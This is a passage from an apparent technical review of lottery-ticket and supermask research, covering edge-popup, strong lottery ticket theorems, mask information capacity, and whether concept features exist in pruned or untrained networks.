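Suppose neuron v has three incoming weights, 0.5, −0.4 and 0.3, with scores 0.9, 0.2 and 0.6, and the algorithm keeps the two with the highest scores. The neurons feeding these weights have outputs 1, 2 and 1. At first the mask keeps 0.5 and 0.3, so the input to v is 0.8. If ∂L/∂Iᵥ = 1, meaning that a lower input would reduce the loss, and the learning rate α is 0.5, the new scores are 0.65, 0.60 and 0.45. The weight −0.4 "pops up" and replaces 0.3, and the input to v falls to 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3. Ramanujan and colleagues proved that a swap like this always lowers the loss on the current batch, provided the loss is smooth enough and the change is small.

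On CIFAR-10, edge-popup did best when it kept between 30 and 70 percent of the weights. Accuracy was worst near the extremes because a subnetwork with very few weights was too small, and one with nearly all of them was close to the original random network, whose answers are random. The gap between masking and training shrank as the networks got wider, and a wide enough Conv6 with half its weights masked matched the trained dense network.

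On ImageNet, the masked networks came fairly close to the accuracy of trained networks of the same design but did not match it. The table gives the masked networks' accuracy, in percent, with 30 percent of the weights kept.

| Network | Trained weights, all kept | Masked random weights | Masked random signs, one size per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 61.7 | 68.6 |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 78.1 | 68.0 | 73.3 |

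The masked Wide ResNet-50 with random signs kept 20.6 million weights. It was as accurate as a trained ResNet-34, which has 21.8 million.

Ramanujan and colleagues call these subnetworks "untrained", which is true of their weights. The masks, however, were optimized on labelled images for 100 epochs, as many as the trained networks were. On ImageNet, that is about 128 million image presentations.

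### A better search of the same weights

Edge-popup doesn't always find a good mask. Its average accuracy was noticeably lower than ordinary training's in every comparison in *Towards Scalable Lottery Ticket Networks using Genetic Algorithms* (2025). In *Double-Scoring*, Christopherson, Colgrove and colleagues (2026) trace part of the difficulty to step 2, where the user must choose in advance how many weights each layer will keep.

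They tested this on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing in ten classes, using a network with three hidden layers of 256 neurons. As they varied the fraction of weights kept, edge-popup's accuracy ranged from 18.6 to 84.4 percent. Some of the best results came from masks that kept many more weights than the target of 10 percent, so subnetwork size explains part of the range. Even so, someone who judged what the random weights "contained" from a single run could have reached very different conclusions depending on the run.

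Double-scoring removes the need to set by hand how many weights each layer keeps. It gives each layer a second set of scores that aren't attached to any weights. The algorithm ranks both sets together and selects the top half, and the layer keeps only the weights whose scores are selected. A layer with four weights, for example, has eight scores, of which four are selected. If three of those four belong to real weights, the layer keeps three weights.

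With a target of 90 percent sparsity, double-scoring reached 82.7 percent accuracy and edge-popup reached 77.7 percent, but double-scoring had removed only 81.3 percent of the weights. With a target of 95 percent, it removed 90 percent and reached 78.0 percent accuracy, practically the same as edge-popup at that size. Double-scoring's advantage on this task is mainly reliability. The main experiments used one small network and three seeds, though the paper also includes a check on a convolutional network with CIFAR-10.

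The same experiments included two older methods, SNIP and GraSP, which choose a mask from gradients measured on a few batches at initialization. With their masks, the untrained network had 9.5 and 11.3 percent accuracy, which is about chance. Training the remaining weights brought both networks above 83 percent. The network with the double-scoring mask started at 82.5 percent and rose to 83.4 after training. So a sparse network can train well even if its accuracy is near chance beforehand, which is another reason to separate the trainability claim from the pre-existence claim.

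### A random network contains nearly everything

Ramanujan and colleagues gave a simple argument for why supermasks should exist. If any given subnetwork has a tiny probability q of having weights close to those of a good trained network, the probability that all S subnetworks miss is about (1 − q)ˢ, which goes to zero as S grows. This treats the subnetworks as independent draws, although they share most of their weights. They conjectured that a large enough random network contains an accurate subnetwork that needs no training, which researchers now call the strong lottery ticket hypothesis.

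*Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Malach, Yehudai and colleagues, 2020) proves a version of the hypothesis for fully connected ReLU networks. For any target network with l layers and weights of bounded size, and any error ε > 0, a random network with 2l layers and enough neurons per layer will, with high probability, contain a subnetwork whose output is within ε of the target's for every input vector of length at most 1. The subnetwork has at most a constant multiple of the target's number of weights.

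The proof builds the target network one weight at a time. To approximate a weight w acting on an input x, it uses a random neuron whose incoming weight is close to w and whose outgoing weight is close to 1, and deletes that neuron's other incoming weights. A ReLU outputs zero for negative inputs, so a second neuron has to handle the negative side, using the identity wx = ReLU(wx) − ReLU(−wx). The probability that both of a random neuron's weights are within ε of the values needed is ε²/4. That is one neuron in 400 for an error of 0.1 and one in 40,000 for an error of 0.01, so the random network has to be very large.

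Pensia, Nagle and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum*, reduced the size dramatically by adding several random weights together instead of looking for a single good one. Suppose the target weight is 0.37 and the random network offers five weights that all feed into the same sum:

0.82, −0.61, 0.47, −0.29, 0.15

The nearest single weight is 0.47, which misses by 0.10. Keeping the first, second and fifth gives 0.82 − 0.61 + 0.15 = 0.36, which misses by only 0.01. Five numbers have 32 subsets, and every extra number doubles that count, so the gaps between the possible sums shrink quickly. Reaching an error of ε with a subset takes a number of random weights proportional to log(1/ε), whereas choosing a single weight takes about 1/ε of them, even in this simplified setting. Choosing the best subset is an instance of the subset-sum problem, which gives the paper its title.

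The same five weights can also approximate a target of −0.45, because −0.61 + 0.15 = −0.46. The mask for 0.37 was 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, and the mask for −0.45 is 0, 1, 0, 0, 1. The random numbers are the same in both cases, so the mask determines which weight the network ends up with.

The same holds for entire networks. Pensia and colleagues proved that, with high probability, a single random network can approximate every target in a large class, given only the right mask for each. The random network must be twice as deep as the target and wider by a logarithmic factor. If a network in the class recognizes dogs, the random network contains an approximation of it. It also contains approximations of a network that labels every dog a lorry and of networks that sort photographs by useless rules. The presence of a dog detector among the subnetworks therefore can't explain why training produces one.

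An experiment in the same paper shows how a trained network can be copied into a mask. Pensia and colleagues trained a two-layer network to 97.19 percent accuracy on MNIST, then used a solver to approximate each of its 397,000 weights with a sum of random numbers. The copy used about 3.7 million random numbers, took 21.5 hours to make on 36 processor cores, and had the same accuracy. Its digit features came from the trained network, and the random numbers were only used to reproduce them.

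A good mask may also be hard to find even when it exists. Malach and colleagues showed that, under standard assumptions about computational hardness, no efficient algorithm is guaranteed to find the best mask for arbitrary data. The same is true of finding the best weights, but methods without such guarantees often work well in practice for both.

### Choosing neurons and choosing weights

Suppose a random network really did have a dog neuron. To make use of it, one would keep that neuron with all its incoming weights and get rid of the neurons that respond to other things. Malach and colleagues asked what this kind of selection can achieve. In a network with one hidden layer, it gives

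f(x) = Σ bᵢ uᵢ ReLU(wᵢ · x)

where wᵢ holds the incoming weights of neuron i, uᵢ is its outgoing weight, and bᵢ is one if the mask keeps the neuron and zero otherwise. Each surviving neuron responds to every image exactly as it did before.

They proved that choosing neurons in this way is equivalent, up to a polynomial increase in width, to a random-features model, in which the hidden layer stays random and only the outgoing weights are trained. In the proof, they treat a very wide layer as many smaller random networks side by side. For each small network, they find the best outgoing weights and keep the neurons whose random outgoing weights are close to them. They then average the results.

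Yehudai and Shamir proved in 2019 that a random-features model can't efficiently approximate even a single ReLU neuron when the inputs are drawn from a normal distribution. Either the number of random features or the size of the weights has to grow exponentially with the number of inputs, and a CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072. The same limit applies to selecting whole neurons. Photographs aren't drawn from a normal distribution, however, and Malach and colleagues also showed that, under a standard condition on the data, neuron selection can fit any finite training set if the layer is wide enough. Still, selecting whole random neurons is a weak general way to obtain a particular feature.

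Deleting single weights is far more powerful because it changes what the neurons compute. For example, a random neuron might read four pixels with weights 0.6, −0.6, 0.5 and −0.5. If all four pixels are equally bright, the positive and negative terms cancel and the neuron outputs zero. Deleting some of its weights can make it compute a feature it didn't compute before. Without the two negative weights, it becomes a brightness detector, whose response to a uniform patch is 1.1 times the brightness. With only the 0.6 and −0.6 weights, it fires when the first pixel is brighter than the second.

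Supermasks like those Zhou, Ramanujan and Christopherson found delete individual weights, so a detector in the masked network may match nothing in the activations of the random dense network. The pre-existence claim requires the dense network to compute its later concept features *before* training. The theorems and experiments on individual weights show only that deleting the right connections could make it compute them.

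### How much a mask can hold

If the random weights don't supply the classifier, the mask must supply it. A mask can do this, even though it is only a list of zeros and ones, because the list is very long.

For a network with N weights, a mask that keeps a fraction p of them can hold up to about N × H(p) bits, where

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is the base-2 logarithm of the number of such masks. With one million weights and half of them kept, H(0.5) = 1, so the mask can hold about one million bits. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and naming one of ten classes takes log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits, so a complete list of the training labels takes about 166,000 bits, about a sixth of the mask's capacity. Even a mask that keeps only 5 percent of the weights can hold about 286,000 bits.

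The network in the FashionMNIST experiments had 334,336 weights. A mask that keeps 10 percent of them can hold about 157,000 bits, compared with about 17,000 bits in the labels of the 5,000 training images.

These figures are upper limits on what a mask can store. A good classifier need not use all of that capacity, and a mask that classifies new images correctly has not simply memorized a list of labels. By these figures, though, a mask is large enough to hold what the network has learned. The weights of a supermask network are random and frozen, so whatever the network has learned from the training images, as opposed to what its architecture provides, must be in the mask.

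Kumar, Luo and Sellke (2024), in *No Free Prune*, build this kind of accounting into a theory of pruning. They define a network's effective number of parameters, up to constants and logarithmic factors, as

p_eff = I(m; D) + (number of weights kept)

where I(m; D) is the mutual information between the mask m and the training data D, meaning the number of bits that one reveals about the other. If the mask was drawn at random, this term is zero and only the kept weights count. A mask learned from data adds to the total as though each of its entries were a small parameter. In the example with one million weights and 5 percent kept, the count is 50,000 for a random mask but could approach 336,000 for a learned one.

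Their theorem concerns networks that fit noisy labels more closely than the true pattern would allow, as large image classifiers commonly do. With n training examples of d numbers each, the steepness of such a network, meaning how sharply its output can change when the input changes a little, is at least on the order of

ε √(nd / p_eff)

where ε measures how far the fit goes below the noise. A network that fits the data smoothly therefore needs a large p_eff, and if it has few weights, the mask has to make up the difference. Kumar and colleagues use this to explain why researchers can find good sparse networks by training first, but rarely by pruning at initialization. They point to experiments from 2020 in which Frankle and others found that popular methods of pruning at initialization barely beat random pruning, and that the same methods improved steadily when applied after more and more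 training.

The theorem applies to sparse networks whose weights are then trained. Kumar and colleagues argue, but do not prove, that iterative magnitude pruning produces masks with high mutual information. Supermasks are a simpler case because their weights are never trained, so only the mask can account for what the network has learned.

According to *A Theoretical Study on Solving Continual Learning* (2022), *Supermasks in Superposition* (2020) fixes one set of random weights and uses edge-popup to learn a separate mask for each task. ("Superposition" here refers to combining masks, not to features that share neurons.) When the user names the task, the program applies the matching mask. A network for digits and a network for clothing would therefore share the same underlying weights, so any difference in what they recognize must come from their masks.

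A supermask is much like a card with holes cut in it, laid over a page of random letters. Depending on where the holes are, the letters that show through can spell almost any short sentence, and a second card will produce a different sentence from the same page. Each card works only on the page it was cut for, just as a supermask works only on the random weights it was learned for. Even so, no one would say that the first sentence was written on the page before the holes were cut.

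Finding one neuron in an untrained network that fired on dogs and on little else would be much better evidence than a supermask that a detector was there before training. Picking one neuron out of a thousand takes about 10 bits, which is too few to describe what dogs look like, so the description would have to be in the weights or the architecture. Picking ten neurons out of a thousand takes about 78 bits, which is still very little. The more bits it takes to pick a detector out of a random network, the weaker the case that it was already there, and a supermask can take hundreds of thousands of bits.

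### What the random weights still decide

The best reply to this argument is that a mask can only select weights. It can't turn a weight of 0.2 into 0.7 or change its sign, so the weights a feature needs must already be present in the right places. A particular random draw might therefore make some features easier to build than others, and a search with limited time would tend to find the easier ones.

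The reply is right that the random weights are a constraint. Even the better version of the masked Wide ResNet-50, which kept 30 percent of its weights, was almost five percentage points less accurate on ImageNet than the trained dense network. Ramanujan and colleagues also found that masking worked better when they widened a network while holding the number of kept weights fixed, which suggests that having more random weights to choose from makes good combinations easier to find.

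But widening the network also increases the number of possible masks. Specifying which one million weights to keep takes about two million bits when there are two million to choose from, and about 3.2 million bits when there are four million. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of having better random weights available from the effect of using a mask that contains more information.

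The distribution the weights are drawn from also matters. On CIFAR-10, edge-popup was much less accurate with weights from certain other standard distributions. But every seed uses the same distribution, so this doesn't support the idea that one lucky draw contains the right concepts. If anything, the results with random signs are evidence against that idea. A network whose weights differ only in a random sign is very unlikely to contain a picture of a dog, yet its masks worked better than those of the network with varied weights.

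A large random network contains subnetworks that compute the right features, but it also contains subnetworks for a vast number of wrong ones, and telling them apart takes training data. Supermasks therefore support a much weaker claim than the original pre-existence reading, and they give no good reason to believe that concept features exist before training.

They leave more room for the precursor claim. In edge-popup's update rule, the change in a connection's score depends on its random weight and on the output of the neuron that feeds into it. Two neurons with different random weights will therefore gain and lose connections differently, even when given the same images. If a dog feature forms during the search, the seed probably affects which neuron carries it. It is harder to say whether the seed also affects *which* concepts form. One could test this by learning masks for several random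 networks from the same photographs and comparing their concept features, but Zhou, Ramanujan, Christopherson and their colleagues judged their masks by accuracy.

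## Whether winning tickets learn the same concepts as the full network

Two networks can be about equally accurate and still differ in how many concept features they have. In *Concept-Monitor*, Khan, Oikarinen and Weng (2023) trained ResNet-50 networks to recognize places, some in the standard way and others with an extra loss term that rewards variety among the neurons' concepts. The standard networks were 49.1 percent accurate and the others 49.3 percent. But in the late layer they examined, an automatic test matched about 544 neurons to a named concept in the standard networks and about 361 in the others. Researchers therefore have to examine the neurons, not just the accuracy, to compare a winning ticket's concept features with the dense network's.

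### Scoring neurons against labelled images

The most direct evidence comes from network dissection, a method that Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Network Dissection*. It uses a collection of images called Broden, whose labels mark which pixels show a given colour, texture, material, object, part of an object or scene. The method tests one unit at a time, where a unit is a channel of a convolutional layer:

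1. Run all the images through the network and find the activation level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5 percent of positions.
2. Enlarge the unit's activation map to the size of each image and mark the region M where it exceeds that level.
3. For each concept, compare M with the region L that carries the concept's label.

The score is the overlap divided by the total area that the two regions cover:

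score = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|

A unit counts as a detector for a concept if the score is above 0.05, which is a lenient standard. Suppose that, across all the images, a unit's active region covers 10,000 pixels, dogs cover 40,000, and the two share 3,000. The score is 3,000/47,000, or about 0.064, so the unit counts as a dog detector even though 70 percent of its active region lies on something else and it misses more than 90 percent of the dog pixels. The score is still well above chance, because an active region that covers 0.5 percent of the pixels at random would score about 0.005 at most, whatever the concept.

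Dissection tests only single units. This is a reasonable start, since *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) found that units match concepts significantly more often than expected for an arbitrary set of directions in the same space. But the method can miss a concept that the network spreads over several neurons, as in superposition. It also measures only whether a unit responds selectively to a concept, so a unit can pass without affecting the network's answers.

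### The same neurons before and after pruning

Frankle and Bau (2019), in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, applied the method to tickets. They considered whether pruning might make concepts easier to find by clearing away clutter, obscure them by forcing the network to compress them, or make no difference. They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet from three seeds, removed 20 percent of the weights in each round, and rewound the rest to their values at an early training step. After each round they dissected the 2,048 units in the last group of layers.

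Pruning barely changed the number of interpretable units, or the number of different concepts they detected, until only 16.8 percent of the weights remained. Both then declined gradually, starting at about the size where accuracy began to fall. Detectors for objects and scenes were less stable than those for simpler properties, and more likely to disappear. *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability* (2024) also found no significant relationship between the pruning rate and a different interpretability score, based on how similar a unit's most activating images are (the correlation was 0.092).

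The number of concept detectors could stay steady even if pruning replaced all the original detectors with new ones. Pruning weights leaves every neuron in position, so Frankle and Bau could compare each unit in the ticket with the same unit in the dense network. With 89 percent of the weights removed, nearly 80 percent of the units that were interpretable in the dense network were still interpretable. About 70 percent of those, or roughly 56 percent of the original detectors, detected the same concept as before.

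That figure comes from a network with 10 percent of its weights remaining, which was slightly too small to match the dense network's accuracy and fell short by about a percentage point. Agreement was higher in larger tickets.

### What chance and a shared start would give

If the positions of detectors in the two networks were unrelated, the share of original detectors that remained interpretable would equal the share of all units that are interpretable. Khan and colleagues' count of 544 out of 2,048 suggests about 27 percent, although they used a different detection method and different training photographs. The surviving units would also have to detect the same concept as in the original network. If detectors were spread evenly over 100 concepts, that would happen 1 percent of the time, making the combined rate about 0.3 percent. Even if half of all detectors responded to a single concept,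 the combined rate would be only about 7 percent, so 56 percent is far more than chance would produce.

The main alternative explanation, rather than luck, is that the ticket and the dense network share their weights at the rewinding step, when some of the neurons' roles may already be taking shape. Khan and colleagues followed a ResNet-18 as it learned to recognize places. After one epoch, its late neurons responded mostly to lines, patterns and textures. Detectors for objects and scenes came later, but two of the three neurons they tracked had settled on their final concepts by about the tenth of 40 epochs. If an early checkpoint already pushes unit 812 towards dogs, any network trained from it may end up with a dog detector there, whether or not it is pruned.

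Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) show in *How Pruning Reshapes Features* how much a shared start can matter. They pruned three language models of one to two billion weights, without retraining them, and used sparse autoencoders to look for features. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary, and researchers treat each direction as a candidate feature. At low levels of pruning, 50 to 80 percent of the unpruned model's directions had a close match in the pruned model's dictionary. Between two autoencoders trained on the *same* model with different seeds, only 1 to 4 percent of directions had a close match.

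Borobia and colleagues take the gap as confirmation that they measured a real effect of pruning. However, they used seed 0 as the reference when comparing models, so the two autoencoders apparently began from the same random weights, while those in the baseline began from different ones. Some of the agreement may therefore come from the autoencoders' shared starting weights. In one case, removing half the weights of Llama 3.2 1B left it largely unable to work, raising its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 17.7 to 2,583, but 51 percent of its directions still matched.

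The matches were concentrated among directions that rarely activate. In the damaged Llama model, 77 percent of the rarest fifth had a match, compared with 1.5 percent of the most frequent fifth. Borobia and colleagues suggest that rare features may belong to specialized circuits within a winning ticket. Rarely active directions may instead match because they receive few updates while the autoencoder trains, and so stay close to the starting values that both autoencoders share.

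Frankle and Bau did not run two controls. The first is a second dense network, trained from the same rewound weights with the examples in a new order and compared unit by unit in the same way. If it also kept about 56 percent of the original detectors, pruning would have changed the concepts no more than a rerun does. That could easily happen, because a unit whose score falls from 0.051 to 0.049 counts as a lost detector. The second control is a network pruned with a random mask that keeps as many weights in each layer as the ticket does. If its units kept their concepts as often as the ticket's, the agreement would come from the shared early weights and not from the ticket's mask.

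Frankle and Bau rewound their tickets to a step after training had begun, so even these controls couldn't show whether the detectors existed at initialization. To find out, researchers would also have to dissect the dense network before training.

### Neurons that pruning alone makes interpretable

Khan and colleagues pruned a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for eight rounds, each time removing 40 percent of the remaining weights and resetting the rest to their original random values. They then examined the neurons before retraining them. To detect concepts, they used CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. They compared each neuron's activations on many images with how strongly CLIP associates the same images with each concept word, and counted a neuron as interpretable if its best match was above a chosen threshold.

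The share of interpretable neurons in the last group of layers rose as pruning continued, although the surviving weights had not changed. Some neurons that matched no concept after the first round of pruning matched a colour by the fourth. Khan and colleagues conclude that pruning can encode concepts without training the weights, and they connect this to Zhou and colleagues' finding that a mask can achieve part of what training does.

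The effect is plausible, but they report its size only as a bar chart and give no figures for a random mask. Removing connections could make neurons simpler regardless of which ones are removed. A neuron that sums hundreds of random inputs responds to a mix of many things, but with only a handful of inputs left, it may happen to follow the amount of red in the image. A random mask that kept the same fraction of each layer would show how many colour neurons come from sparsity alone. The final network also wasn't a winning ticket, because its accuracy after retraining was 91.2 percent, compared with 94.3 percent for the dense network. Eight rounds of pruning had left it with about 1.7 percent of the weights.

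Even taken at face value, the result gives the pre-existence claim little support. The featured neurons had no recognizable concept until the mask changed what they computed, so pruning created these detectors rather than uncovering them. The concepts were also simple, such as colours, whereas a ResNet-18 that Khan and colleagues trained normally on CIFAR-10 had 15 neurons for dogs, 11 for cars and 10 for cats in the same part of the network.

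### When the concepts change

Unlike Frankle and Bau, Ghosh and Batmanghelich (2023) found in *Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis with Explainability Methods* that their pruned networks relied on different concepts from the originals. They pruned a ResNet-50 that identifies 200 species of bird and an Inception network that classifies skin lesions as benign or malignant, removing 10 percent of the weights per round.

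They built a concept bottleneck on top of each network. For the lesions, this means learning a direction q in the network's activations Φ(x) for each named concept, such as irregular streaks, and scoring each image by

c = Φ(x)·q / ‖q‖²

For the birds, the concept scores come from a probe trained on the concept labels supplied with the images. For both birds and lesions, a linear classifier then predicts the class from the concept scores alone, and its largest weights indicate which concepts matter most for each class. For the house sparrow, the top three before pruning were a grey breast, black upperparts and a brown primary colour. With 23 percent of the network's weights left, they were a grey breast, a notched tail and a cone-shaped bill. For malignant lesions, the pruned network's top three included a typical pigment network, which is not a clinical sign of malignancy.

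These weren't winning tickets, though. With about 28 percent of the weights left, the bird network's accuracy had fallen from 84.8 to 48 percent. A network that had lost that much accuracy would probably lose some concepts too. Frankle and Bau also saw concepts disappear once accuracy fell, so the two studies are consistent.

The concept bottleneck also may not show which concepts the pruned network used. In the later rounds, the bottleneck was 66 percent accurate, while the network it was supposed to explain was only 48 percent accurate, so the bottleneck's weights can't faithfully describe how that network reached its answers. They show which concepts a second classifier could extract and use. Many of the bird concepts also overlap, such as blue forehead, blue crown and blue nape, so a small change in the weights can reorder the top three concepts.

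Ghosh and Batmanghelich also made heatmaps with Grad-CAM, a method that estimates which parts of an image raised the score of a class. Grad-CAM weights each channel in a convolutional layer by the average effect of its activations on that score, sums the weighted maps, and keeps the positive part. The original network's heatmaps covered the bird, while those of the heavily pruned network also covered the background. This fits the pruned network's loss of accuracy, but heatmaps are weak evidence about features. Ghosh and Batmanghelich acknowledge earlier work showing that such maps can highlight the right region even when the network's internal representation is scrambled.

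### Attention heads in BERT

Work on language models has included one of the controls that the vision studies lacked. *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning* (Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky, 2020) studied BERT, a language model that developers train on a large body of text and then adapt, or fine-tune, to a particular task. BERT has 144 attention heads, components that move information between the words of a sentence. Earlier studies had linked some heads to grammatical relations, so one might expect pruning to keep the heads with linguistic roles.

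Prasanna and colleagues removed whole attention heads and other large blocks from BERT for as long as it kept 90 percent of its performance on a task. They did this for nine language tasks, each with five random seeds for the layer that fine-tuning adds on top. The surviving heads varied between seeds, with agreement of 0.15 to 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If those heads held the linguistic knowledge that a task needs, roughly the same ones should have survived each time. At any stage of pruning, for most heads, removing one did about as little harm as removing another.

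They then looked at the heads that survived under every seed. Many heads have simple patterns, such as always attending to the next word or to punctuation. Only those with more varied patterns could have a real linguistic role. The correlation between surviving under every seed and having a varied pattern was 0.015, or 0.025 when they accounted for the size of the vectors each head passes on.

The comparison with random subnetworks supports the same conclusion. After fine-tuning, subnetworks of randomly chosen heads and blocks mostly did about as well as the selected ones. Even subnetworks made largely from the discarded parts averaged 0.67 across the tasks, compared with 0.52 for a randomly initialized BERT of the same size. Useful information was evidently spread through most of the model. But the subnetworks were large, often more than half of BERT, so a random one would share many heads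 with the selected one. The knowledge could also lie in combinations of heads, which this analysis would miss.

When Prasanna and colleagues pruned individual weights, however, random subnetworks did worse than selected ones. *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Pre-trained BERT Networks* (2020) used BERT's original training task, filling in hidden words, to find a mask, then tested it on ten other tasks. For five of them, the mask was a winning ticket even at the highest level of pruning at which the researchers could find one. A mask that works for several tasks may preserve something general about language, but this test measured performance and didn't identify any features. Both studies started from weights already trained extensively on text, so neither is evidence about what random weights contain.

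### Sparsity during training

Frankle and Bau found that pruning didn't make ResNet-50 any easier to interpret. But sparsity can help when it is imposed throughout training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained language models on Python code, setting all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every step. They gradually reduced the number of nonzero weights allowed, usually over the first half of training, to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. They also allowed only about one in four activations to be nonzero at a time.

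They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. To find the smallest circuit that could still perform each task, they learned a mask over neurons and channels and froze everything outside it at its average activation. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same overall loss. The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones, and an attention head copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string.

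A learned mask can create a function that the full network doesn't have, so Gao and colleagues also tested the circuits in the intact models. Removing just a circuit's few nodes severely damaged performance on its task. They also used a circuit to predict a mistake. One model estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text, so a very long list should dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. The full model did make this error, and so did dense models of similar ability. These tests are much better evidence than a dissection score that a network *uses* a concept feature.

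*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the finding to single connections. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in these transformers can be interpreted individually, a far larger fraction than in dense models.

Much of the difference from pruning is probably due to when the sparsity is imposed. A ticket's mask comes from a finished dense network, and the ticket largely relearns that network's solution. If the dense network spread a concept over many neurons, the ticket is likely to do the same. In Gao and colleagues' models, the limit on nonzero weights applies while the features are forming. A neuron with only a few connections can't easily take part in dozens of concepts, so gradient descent tends to find solutions that keep the concepts separate. Gao and colleagues could also give each concept more room by widening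 a model without adding nonzero weights, whereas a ticket has no more neurons than its dense network.

The two studies are hard to compare directly because they used different architectures, data and measures of interpretability, and ResNet-50 tickets keep at least a hundred times as large a share of their weights as the sparsest transformers. The limit on the transformers' activations also contributed to the result. The sparse transformers need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, and some concepts in their more complex circuits still shared neurons.

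Training selects a sparse subnetwork in these transformers, consistent with the selection claim, but only because the rule requires it. The selection can also change during training. Gradients still reach the weights that the rule has set to zero, so a connection can drop out at one step and return later.

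## What untrained networks already respond to

The most direct test of the pre-existence claim is to measure how a dense network responds before any training or pruning. A short calculation gives a rough idea of the result.

### How close a random neuron comes to a feature

Suppose a concept corresponds to a direction φ in the activations of one layer, and a neuron in the next layer has random incoming weights w. Their overlap is the cosine of the angle between them:

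overlap = w·φ / (‖w‖ ‖φ‖)

An overlap of 1 means a neuron responds only to this feature, and an overlap of 0 means the feature has no effect on it. In d dimensions, a random neuron's overlap averages zero and is typically about 1/√d in size, which is 0.03 for d = 1,000. Among n random neurons, the largest overlap is on average no more than about √(2 ln n / d). For 1,000 neurons that limit is 0.12, and the largest overlap is usually about 0.10.

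Suppose the activations vary equally in all 1,000 directions, and a dog in the picture shifts them along φ by three standard deviations. A neuron aligned with φ could then separate dog pictures from an equal number of others with 93 percent accuracy. For a neuron with an overlap of 0.12, the shift is only 0.36 standard deviations and the accuracy is about 57 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Directions other than φ account for more than 98 percent of the variance in that neuron's input.

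This neuron is nearly useless as a dog detector, yet a statistical test could identify it. With 200 dog pictures and 200 others, its average inputs for the two groups would differ by about 3.6 standard errors, which is significant at P < 0.001. Gradient descent might be able to enlarge such a slight advantage, as the precursor claim supposes, but the advantage itself isn't a concept feature.

Much larger overlaps are extremely unlikely in 1,000 dimensions. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) uses an overlap of 0.8 as the threshold for whether a method has recovered a known feature. A layer would need more than 10²²⁰ random neurons before one could expect an overlap that large. In ten dimensions, though, about one random neuron in 640 exceeds it. If the inputs vary mainly along a few directions, some random neurons will match one of those directions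 by chance. Photographs vary a great deal in coarse properties, such as where the light and dark areas lie, so one would expect random neurons to respond to these properties.

### Units that respond to faces

The calculation covers a single layer, and several layers of random weights might do better. Baek, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, tested this by giving random weights to AlexNet, an image classifier with five convolutional layers. They showed it 200 grey pictures from each of six categories: faces, scrambled faces, hands, horns, flowers and chairs. Brightness, contrast, size and position were similar across categories. The last convolutional layer has 43,264 units, counting each channel at each position in the image as one unit.

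Baek and colleagues called a unit face-selective if it responded significantly more to faces than to any other category, at P < 0.001. On average, 250 units per network met this criterion, or about 0.6 percent. They didn't correct for the number of units tested, but if no unit had any preference, fewer than 43 should have passed by chance. The result held when they made the random weights much smaller or twice as large, so it doesn't depend on one particular set of random weights.

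Unlike a supermask, these units leave the whole random network intact, and picking one of them out of 43,264 takes only about 15 bits.

In control tests, the units responded more to whole faces than to scrambled ones or to images that kept a face's texture but not its arrangement. They also responded to four new sets of faces, and their response was weaker when faces were upside down. Brightness, contrast and local texture therefore can't explain the result, and the units must be responding to something about the overall arrangement. Their average selectivity, measured as the difference between mean responses in standard deviations, was comparable to that of neurons recorded in monkeys.

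An arrangement can still be much simpler than the concept of a face. An oval with dark patches in the right places might excite the same units, and testing this would require pictures of other objects with the same layout. Faces also weren't the only objects that units preferred. Among the units that Baek and colleagues examined in detail, 772 preferred horns, 465 faces, 107 flowers, 63 chairs and 7 hands.

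Only 39 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes had units selective for them. The classes with the most selective units tended to have simple shapes. Classes whose images clustered more tightly in the layer's activations also tended to have more selective units (the correlation was 0.59). Random layers seem to separate a few visually simple categories from the rest.

Average face-selectivity fell when Baek and colleagues trained the network on ordinary ImageNet, which contains faces but has no face label. It rose when they added a labelled face category, but even then the trained networks had fewer face-selective units than the untrained ones. These results compare whole populations of units. To support the pre-existence claim, researchers would have to track individual units and find that those selective at the start carry the face feature at the end.

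Other groups disagree about how robust the selectivity is. *Invariance of object detection in untrained deep neural networks* reports object-selective units in a random AlexNet, using nine categories with similar controls. *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* also reports some selective units, but substantially fewer than in trained networks.

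Two critiques from 2026 are more negative. *Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex* identified candidate units for faces and scenes in an untrained ResNet-50, but their preference disappeared on new image sets. *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity* reports selective units in trained networks but none in untrained ones. The second paper required a difference of more than seven standard errors (t > 7), a much stricter criterion. The best neuron in the worked example, at 3.6, would pass Baek's threshold but fail this one, so the threshold may explain part of the disagreement. Architecture may also explain some of it, since ResNet-50 differs a good deal from AlexNet.

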